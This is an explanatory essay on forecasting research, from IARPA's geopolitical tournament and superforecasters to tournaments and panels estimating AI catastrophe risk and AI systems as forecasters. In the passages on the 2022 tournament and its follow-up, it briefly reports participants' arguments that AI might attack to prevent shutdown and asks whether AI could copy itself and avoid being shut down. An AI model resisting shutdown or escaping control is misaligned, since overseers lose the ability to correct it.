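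Every day, each team sent its probabilities to an independent evaluator, who calculated Brier scores once the outcomes were known. The scores use the two-sided scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. IARPA wanted a team to beat the unweighted average of a control group's forecasts by more than 50 per cent.

The Good Judgment Project, Mellers and Tetlock's team, started its first year with 2,246 volunteers recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that volunteers needed a degree and had to take about two hours of tests. Most were American men, and nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate training. They received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, however accurate they were. They were amateur forecasters, but they were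 much better educated than the general public.

Good Judgment won easily. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that its best method reduced the Brier score by 60 per cent compared with the control group's simple average, and by 40 per cent compared with the other teams. If the control group had scored 0.40, a 60 per cent reduction would mean a score of 0.16. IARPA then ended the contest between teams, and Good Judgment continued alone for the last two years, according to a Good Judgment page summarised by Longterm Wiki.

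Some of the lead over the other teams may have come from having more forecasters and keeping them longer. Forecasting took about an hour a week, and *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program* reports that four of the five teams struggled to recruit and keep enough people.

### What each part of the method added

Good Judgment randomly assigned its volunteers to different working conditions to measure the effects of training and teamwork. Tetlock and colleagues credit training with an improvement of about 10 per cent over no training, and teams or prediction markets with about 10 per cent over working alone. The statistical method for combining forecasts added about 35 per cent over a simple average. Better recruitment and retention explained roughly a tenth of Good Judgment's lead over other teams' forecasters.

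If the gains from training, teamwork and the algorithm multiplied, the score would fall to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.65, or about 53 per cent of the control group's, an improvement of 47 per cent. The rest of the 60 per cent improvement may have come from selecting the best forecasters. This estimate is rough because averaging already cancels some of the errors that training and teamwork correct.

In about 45 minutes of training in probability, volunteers learned to start with a reference class, meaning a set of similar past events, and ask how often the outcome had occurred. They also learned to average estimates from models, polls and experts, and to avoid overconfidence. Other volunteers trained in building scenarios, which helped less than the training in probability but more than no training. A single session at the start of the season was still improving scores months later.

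In the first year, teams of up to 25 people shared news articles and criticised one another's reasoning on a website. Another group worked alone but could see how other people's forecasts were distributed. This group did better than people who saw no one else's forecasts but worse than the teams, so discussion seems to have helped in ways other than letting people copy the crowd.

After the first year, the project took its 60 best performers, roughly the top 2 per cent, called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12. The table gives average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month:

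| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, trained in probability | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained in probability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Kokotajlo gives 0.53 as the score for guessing evenly among the possible answers that year. Untrained people working alone were therefore slightly better than guessing in a question's first week. Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as those people were in the final week.

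As a group, the superforecasters did not fall back towards the average, although sceptics had expected them to, as people do after a lucky year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports the same result for a second year running. About 70 per cent of individual superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, so luck had some part in who reached the top 2 per cent.

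Why they improved is less clear. The project gave all its best performers the title of superforecaster, a place on an elite team and stimulating colleagues at once, and left no comparable group without them. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question, compared with about 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Frequent updating would help most towards the end of a question, but the superforecasters were already well ahead in the first week. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a paper Tetlock co-wrote, examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants and found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy.

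The forecasters still made some characteristic mistakes. When they gave a probability of 100 per cent in the first fifth of a question's life, they were right only about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues blame a failure to update.

Forecasters using good methods also did badly on one question with a surprising outcome. The question, asked in September 2011, was whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20 per cent, the historical rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved yes. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working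 alone. One result doesn't show that the 20 per cent estimate was wrong, since events with that probability should happen one time in five.

### Pushing the average towards 0 or 1

The largest measured gain came from the way the project combined forecasts. Its best method used each person's most recent forecast and gave more weight to people with good records. It then "extremised" the weighted average, meaning that it moved the average away from 50 per cent. A simple version of the rule is

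new forecast = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the average and a is a number greater than 1. With a = 2, an average of 70 per cent becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 per cent. The official case study gives an example in which 70 per cent becomes 90, which would take an a of about 2.6. An average of exactly 50 per cent stays where it is.

This makes sense when forecasters know different things. Suppose two people start at 50 per cent, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70. Their average is 70 per cent, but someone who had both pieces would be more confident than either. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of 49 to 9, or about 84 per cent. The rule with a = 2 gives the same answer. If both people had instead read the same newspaper article, the right answer would still be 70 per cent, and a should be 1.

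The best value of a therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, and the project tuned it to the tournament. Good Judgment has since found that such algorithms generally do little to improve superforecasters' predictions, perhaps because these forecasters have already shared what they know with each other.

Rare catastrophes are a different matter. Suppose the average forecast is 3 per cent, which was the median AI expert's estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100. With a = 2, the rule gives

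0.03² / (0.03² + 0.97²) = 0.0009 / 0.9418 ≈ 0.1%

The adjustment turns a risk of 1 in 33 into one of about 1 in 1,000. The case study's stronger adjustment would make it about 1 in 8,000. Switching between the two values of *a* changes a 70 per cent forecast by only six points, but it changes the estimated probability of the catastrophe eightfold.

The rule may also move a forecast in the wrong direction. It treats 50 per cent as the starting point, so any lower figure counts as evidence that the event will not happen. Suppose two people start from a base rate of 1 per cent, and each finds independent evidence that raises their estimate to 3 per cent. Each piece of evidence has roughly tripled the odds, so someone with both would put the chance at about 9 per cent. The rule would instead lower the 3 per cent estimate to 0.1 per cent.

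The tournament data could not have revealed this fault, because the organisers avoided questions with very small probabilities and errors of this size barely change the Brier score. Extremising forecasts of catastrophe requires both a rule that starts from a sensible base rate and some evidence that the forecasters' reasons are independent.

### The claim about classified information

In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported, citing a participant in the project, that the top forecasters had done about 30 per cent better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. People have since repeated the claim as proof that talented amateurs beat intelligence professionals.

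The usual evidence that Good Judgment's forecasts were more accurate than intelligence analysts' is an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues. It covered 139 questions from the tournament's third year that also appeared on the intelligence agencies' classified prediction market. Good Judgment's best method had a Brier score of 0.15, where lower is better, and the classified market had 0.23, a difference of 34.7 per cent.

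The study cannot have been the main basis for the column. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, point out that fewer than a fifth of those 139 questions had closed when Ignatius wrote it. They do not know what he had seen.

The comparison was also uneven, mainly because it set the analysts' prediction market against an algorithm that combined the volunteers' forecasts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Arb Research, 2022) reports that when Good Judgment ran a prediction market for its volunteers, it did about as well as the analysts' market. The simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. The volunteers took a clear lead only after the algorithm had weighted and extremised their forecasts. Nobody applied the same algorithm to the analysts' forecasts, which would have been the fair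 test.

The winning method pooled forecasts from both superforecasters and regular forecasters, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler concede that there are no data directly comparing superforecasters in a market with the analysts' market. Goldstein and colleagues had also picked the winning method after seeing the results of many methods. They replied that several others came within 2 per cent of it, which suggests that this choice made little difference.

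Other differences between the volunteers and the analysts are harder to measure. Good Judgment paid its volunteers a little. The analysts may have been forecasting outside their specialities, as when an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasts the price of the rouble. They may also have given secret information too much weight because it was secret.

The study averaged each question's score over the days it was open, and many questions closed as soon as the event happened. On a question due to run for 100 days, the first day's forecast decides the whole score if the event happens that day, but only a hundredth of it if the event never happens. A forecaster can therefore gain by starting with too high a probability. Good Judgment's volunteers had worked under this rule, whereas the analysts' market rewarded them differently.

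Market design also affects accuracy. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. Markets with an automated trader, which always offers a price, were more accurate than markets in which buyers and sellers had to find each other. The analysts' market used the more accurate design, so design is unlikely to explain the gap. Arb Research thinks the analysts' market suffered from too little trading, which is hard to avoid on a network that few people are allowed to use.

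This evidence supports the claim that well-educated volunteers without access to secrets roughly matched analysts with access when both groups used a market. It does not support the claim that amateurs beat analysts by 30 per cent. At least for questions like these, the result is still uncomfortable for agencies that spend heavily on collecting secrets.

### The classified market and written reports

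Analysts do most of their work in written reports rather than on prediction markets. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the accuracy of forecasts from the two. Stastny and Lehner took 99 forecasts from 41 classified reports, each written jointly by leading specialists from several agencies, and posted them as questions on the market.

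The reports expressed their forecasts in words, so the researchers asked five experienced analysts to estimate the probability each one implied. These estimates differed from the actual outcomes by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 30 for the market's prices.

The market had newer information, because at least 13 days passed between a report's publication and the posting of its questions. Stastny and Lehner checked in two ways whether this explained the result. The market's advantage was smaller after long delays, whereas newer information would be expected to make it larger. They also asked the readers to adjust their interpretation of each report for later events, and the average error fell only to 39 points.

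Neither the reports nor the market was well calibrated. Of the 24 events to which the reports seemed to give a chance of around 70 per cent, eight happened. The market did no better in that range, where four of 15 events happened. Both predicted too many dramatic events, unlike the Canadian analysts in Mandel and Barnes's study, who were underconfident. Stastny and Lehner suspect that their questions were unusually hard.

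David Mandel, the co-author of the Canadian study, reanalysed the data in *Too soon to tell* (2019). The five readers had also given their own forecasts, before and after reading each report. These average Brier scores are on the simple scale from 0 to 1:

| Source of the forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading the report | 0.194 |
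| Readers' interpretation of the report | 0.252 |
| Interpretation adjusted for later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own view after reading the report | 0.150 |

Five people working alone had matched a market with several hundred regular traders. After reading the reports, they seemed to do better than the market, though the difference could be due to chance. Mandel concluded that the study did not establish an advantage for the market, let alone one that came from the wisdom of crowds.

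Mandel also doubted that the readers had measured what the reports meant. Their interpretations correlated with their own prior opinions at 0.52, and the readers who forecast best also inferred the most accurate forecasts from the reports. Some correlation is natural, because sensible readers should often agree with sensible reports. But when two or more readers interpreted the same forecast, their figures differed by 50 points or more in 22 of 83 cases, so the wording was vague enough that the score depended heavily on who read it.

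This ambiguity is a problem for the reports as well as for the study, because if experienced analysts can read the same sentence as 20 per cent and as 70, so can the officials who act on it. The reports still seemed to have some value beyond their forecasts. In 37 cases a reader moved away from a report's conclusion after reading it, and in 32 of those the reader's forecast became more accurate. Stastny and Lehner infer that the reports explained the causes of events well enough for readers to draw better conclusions than the writers had.

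Mandel proposed a cleaner trial, with some analysts answering a set of questions in the traditional way and others using the market. One group could use the ICD 203 probability words and another numbers, so nobody would have to guess afterwards what the analysts meant.

### What the agencies kept

The agencies circulated Good Judgment's training module, but no office permanently took over the prediction market. Samotin and colleagues found that the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, took responsibility for the market and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was not a research funder's job.

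Some of the professionals interviewed thought the market was no use. One former analyst saw it as a pastime for "people who were bored" and had no real job. Another interviewee said that most major decisions do not depend on whether a chance is 20 or 40 per cent. That may be true of some decisions, but the difference would surely matter to a government deciding whether to evacuate an embassy.

Sixty per cent of interviewees supported requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. Several interviewees also thought that crowd forecasting needed a senior supporter, such as an official who asked to see the forecasts.

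Resistance to scoring goes beyond the market. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, note that the agencies do not systematically check the accuracy of their estimates. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, found that many people in the agencies preferred critical review to measurement.

IARPA continued the research with its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which combined human forecasts with automated ones. Another programme, Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS), studied judgements about what would have happened if events had gone differently. Such judgements are closer to what policymakers need to know when they choose between options, but they are harder to score because nobody can observe the alternative outcome.

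The British government took a more practical approach with Cosmic Bazaar, its internal forecasting platform. According to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, civil servants, intelligence professionals, diplomats and academics of varying seniority anonymously answer questions about geopolitical flashpoints, and the site encourages them to debate. Anonymity addresses one obstacle IARPA met, analysts' reluctance to give numbers that others could hold against them. Samotin and colleagues suggest studying the platform to learn how design affects adoption. Such a study would need to show whether the platform's forecasts reach ministers, since the American market also attracted plenty of forecasters.

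### Where the results apply

The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 days at most. Forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they looked, but across the four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. In Tetlock's earlier study, 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Kokotajlo interprets the research as showing that world events are somewhat predictable up to two years ahead, and much less so five, ten or twenty years ahead.

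The organisers also had to be able to determine the answer to every question. This excluded many of the questions that matter most to governments, such as whether a rival's intentions have changed. A team can replace such a question with several narrower ones, as Foretell did, but the result then depends on whether the team chose the right ones.

The forecasters also had frequent feedback. In the second year they answered an average of 65 questions each, and could see their scores and a leaderboard of the best performers. Mellers and colleagues compare them with weather forecasters and expert bridge players, who are also well calibrated and learn quickly whether they were right.

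Questions about advanced AI often meet none of these conditions. Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, accepted that the tournament does not directly show whether anyone can predict the answers to such questions. But he expected its lessons to carry over, because people who were accurate on one kind of political question tended to be accurate on others. That is a fair reason to prefer a proven forecaster to an unproven one, but it is little help in estimating how accurate the proven forecaster will be. Arb Research thought that technical knowledge might matter more in machine learning than in geopolitics, though it gave this only a 40 per cent probability.

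## Forecasting tournaments on AI risk

The questions in IARPA's tournament closed within months, and the organisers avoided asking about very unlikely events. Forecasts of AI catastrophe lack both advantages. In 2022 Tetlock's group, the Forecasting Research Institute, held a tournament in which participants estimated how likely AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers were to kill much or all of humanity by 2100.

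### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk, so the two numbers must be swapped. The experts included 32 AI specialists, along with people who studied nuclear weapons, biology, climate or long-run risk in general. They were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 per cent had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

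The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers then merged teams so that the two groups could argue with each other. In the last stage, participants read another team's arguments and made their final forecasts.

The organisers could not pay people for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say and earn more for accuracy. Someone who thought the risk was 20 per cent could say so and still win money by correctly predicting that most others would say 1 per cent. But reciprocal scoring rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, so it would not expose an error that they all shared. The organisers also offered prizes for persuasive written arguments.

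In a post written with the institute, Hadshar gives the median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction from AI. A catastrophe is defined as AI causing the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
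| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction.

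Much of the argument was about whether an AI system could kill everyone even if it tried. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, that reaching them all would be very hard, and that people would defend themselves. Others replied that AI systems might improve themselves until they found a way, might attack to prevent a shutdown, and might need to succeed only once.

The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088 per cent among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, and 0.24 per cent among the top fifth of AI experts (just five people). This would favour the lower estimates if people who predict others' forecasts well also predict distant events more accurately, but nobody has shown that they do. The superforecasters' advantage at this task also came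 entirely from predicting one another's forecasts. They are a small community and have often discussed forecasts together, so they may simply have known what their colleagues thought.

### Why argument changed few minds

Hardly anyone changed their mind during the four months, even among the most active participants. Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, they described teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous members, hastily written notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. Many were tired by the time experts and superforecasters met. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

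A follow-up project in April and May 2023 removed some of these problems. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes how 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it spent eight weeks reading and holding discussions online and by video call. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

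The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent, though many participants said something other than the arguments had moved them. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the sceptics' position, since they spent a median of 80 hours on the project, but it is harder to rule out for the concerned group, who spent a median of 31.

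The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance, and the concerned group 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. A survey after the main tournament also suggests that disagreement about extinction risk remains when forecasters assume AGI will arrive. Superforecasters who answered it put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225 per cent, or 1 per cent if AGI arrived by 2070. AI experts put it at 2 per cent, or 6 per cent on the same assumption. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it.

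The concerned group gave a median date of 2045 for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics gave 2450. The groups were closer on the long-term risk. The concerned group saw a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics a 30 per cent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years.

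The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and others died out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. The concerned group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems first.

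One of the best questions the groups found was whether METR or a similar organisation would report by 2030 that AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. By the groups' own estimates, the answer would close only 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between their median members. Because the groups agree about most of what will happen by 2030, they cannot learn much from those events about why they disagree over 2100.

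Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants in the main tournament looked for evidence to support what they already believed, and did so more freely because they would never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. As evidence, the researchers report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

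The pattern in the forecasts is weak evidence for this theory, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive after 2030 would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. The misjudgement of other people's views is harder to explain as sincere reasoning about AI, although it could come from spending most of one's time with people who share the worry. The superforecasters were as safe from embarrassment over their forecasts for 2100 as the experts were, so the theory is no reason to trust the superforecasters' estimate more.

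### Checking the short-run forecasts

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Participants finished forecasting at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the results on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

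| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups forecast badly, but the experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are far from independent, because better language models raised all the scores together, so they may provide little more evidence than a single result. If they were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, or about 65 to 1.

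On climate technology, however, the experts' optimism made their forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

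The median of the participants' forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. This is the tournament's clearest measured improvement, but the figure combines all subjects, so it does not show how much taking the median helped on AI. The organisers could also have achieved it without any debate, because it came from combining answers.

A harder test is to compare the forecasts with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule. The pooled forecast may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. On the AI benchmarks, the no-change rule would have done very badly. A claim that the tournament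 improved an estimate of AI progress would require evidence that it did better than a trend line, and the published results do not provide it.

Other forecasting efforts have had mixed success. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier contest on the site Metaculus, which offered cash prizes, had also underestimated progress on benchmarks. Forecasts for the single year 2025 were better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the best score was 40.7. But on the Cybench hacking puzzles, forecasters expected 62 per cent and AI reached 82. People seem able to predict results on some benchmarks a year ahead, but the tournament's forecasters had to predict the olympiad result almost three years ahead.

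The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but the correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of risk by 2100 was close to zero for every danger. Few of those questions were about AI, so the result doesn't rule out a link between accuracy on AI specifically and views about AI risk. But the participants most and least worried about AI had also largely agreed on 45 short-run indicators, so there is little difference between their short-run forecasts to test.

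### The expert panel and the biological study

In 2025 the institute began surveying a larger group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of computer scientists, economists, people in the technology industry and other experts, whose forecasts the institute compares with those of superforecasters and the general public. The panel is due to run for three years, so the institute can record when people change their minds.

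An early report from the panel shows how easily forecasts about future scenarios can be misinterpreted. According to discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its account of one question. Panellists had predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the closest match to reality, but the institute had presented their answers as the scenarios' probabilities. The two can be very different. If people expect the world to end up halfway between two scenarios, they may predict an even split of votes without thinking that either scenario has a 50 per cent chance of coming true.

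Since then, superforecasters have moved towards the experts. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, both groups raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Both groups see an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047, three years earlier than the median expert.

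These forecasts suggest that the superforecasters' old estimate of extinction risk may be too low. An 80 per cent chance of AGI, with a 50 per cent chance that it comes by 2047 if it comes at all, means at least a 40 per cent chance by 2070. In 2022, the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 1 per cent if AGI came by 2070. Multiplying the two gives a minimum risk of 0.4 per cent, compared with their overall estimate of 0.225 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because the definitions of AGI differ and the panels have different members. It suggests that someone who has come to expect faster progress since 2022 should also have raised their estimate of the risk, unless they have a reason to think AGI is less dangerous than they thought before.

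The panel has also continued to underestimate progress. On 20 April 2026, by METR's measure, the longest software tasks an AI model could complete with 80 per cent reliability took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, the rate METR had published in March 2025, so the forecasters may have extended a trend that was already out of date.

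The next survey dealt with catastrophe, using the same definition as the 2022 tournament. Experts gave separate forecasts for a world in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports these medians:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
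|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The AI experts surveyed in 2022 put the risk at 12 per cent by 2100 without assuming rapid progress. The new panel's experts gave a lower figure even for the rapid case, and their figure for the slow case was close to the earlier superforecasters' 2.13 per cent. The two surveys were four years apart and asked different questions, but the most likely reason for the difference is that the institute invited different people. The choice of experts seems to have changed the expert estimate more than four months of argument did, so a figure such as 3 or 12 per cent should come with a description of who gave it.

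The panel also forecasts smaller disasters, and these forecasts are more likely to be testable against real events. Here superforecasters were more worried than experts, with the median superforecaster giving a 70 per cent chance, and the median expert 62 per cent, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

*Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (2025), a separate study by the Forecasting Research Institute, examined how large language models might affect the risk of human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the annual chance of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts did not expect that before 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level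 in April 2025. The experts also thought that safeguards on models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the risk back down to about 0.4 per cent.

Nobody can yet check the estimates of 0.3 and 1.5 per cent, but the study was useful in a way the extinction forecasts were not. It linked a higher risk to a test that someone could run immediately and to measures that a government could take. It also revealed within months, rather than years, that the experts were wrong about AI progress.

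### AI systems as forecasters

Human forecasters are slow and expensive, and AI systems can now do much of the same work. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on dataset questions, which concern published statistics such as share prices, and market questions, which come from forecasting websites. In October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, still trailed the superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave it a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better), and *AI forecasting in 2026* puts the superforecasters' score at 0.081. A few months later, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the trend and projected a tie for November 2026.

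The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. In the expert panel's survey published in February, the median date for AI to beat the benchmark's human score was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public, as Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses. These forecasts have not yet been proven wrong, since the AI systems have only tied with the superforecasters, but the dates look too late.

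Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast* (2026). It objects that the human score dates from July 2024 and comes from people who worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating help make superforecasters accurate. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model was shown, so the model may have copied them. The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human score ages, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

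The human forecasters may also have copied the market prices. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entrants with the prices they had been given. After correcting for the number of comparisons, no entrant did better than the market price, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Ties on the market questions are therefore little evidence of who could forecast events that have no market, which include most catastrophic risks.

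Contests on Metaculus provide more recent human scores. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 in spring 2026. By the summer, the lead was 0.26, which Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found could easily be due to chance. Four of the professionals still finished ahead of every bot. In August, bots held five of the top ten places in a separate Metaculus contest, and Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdrew his earlier judgement that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville now works with a company that makes one of the bots. Because the contests cover future events, they are more convincing than tests on past events whose outcomes may be in a model's training data.

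The best AI systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary short-run questions, but both appear to underestimate the speed of AI progress. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they have done so every year. As an example, Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year.

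Policy also depends heavily on conditional forecasts, such as how much a safeguard would reduce a risk. When the institute tested AI systems on these about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Researchers there told Alexander that the systems had improved but were probably still behind top superforecasters. The researchers are now testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes. The game may show whether a system understands cause and effect, but not whether it understands AI risk, because nobody can rerun the real world in this way.

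### Why scores cannot settle the extinction dispute

Extinction forecasts would be hard to score even with better forecasters. If AI causes extinction by 2100, the experts' 3 per cent will have been a better forecast than the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, but nobody will be left to calculate the scores. If it does not, the experts' Brier score is 0.03², or 0.0009, and the superforecasters' is 0.0038², or about 0.000014. The difference is less than 0.0009. A forecaster who says 49 per cent instead of 50 on an unrelated event that does not happen improves their score by 0.0099, about 11 times as much.

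Changing the scoring rule would not help much, because the trouble lies in the evidence. The probability of survival is 99.62 per cent on the superforecasters' estimate and 97 per cent on the experts'. Survival therefore favours the superforecasters by

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

to 1. Someone who began by thinking each group equally likely to be right would end the century 50.7 per cent confident in the superforecasters.

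Forecasters of more common dangers can avoid this problem by collecting many cases. If a hundred independent risks each had a 3 per cent chance of happening, the chance that none would happen would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. At 0.38 per cent each, it would be about 68 per cent. If none happened, the evidence would therefore favour the lower figure by about 14 to 1. Insurers learn about rare fires this way, but forecasters of human extinction cannot, because there is only one human species to observe.

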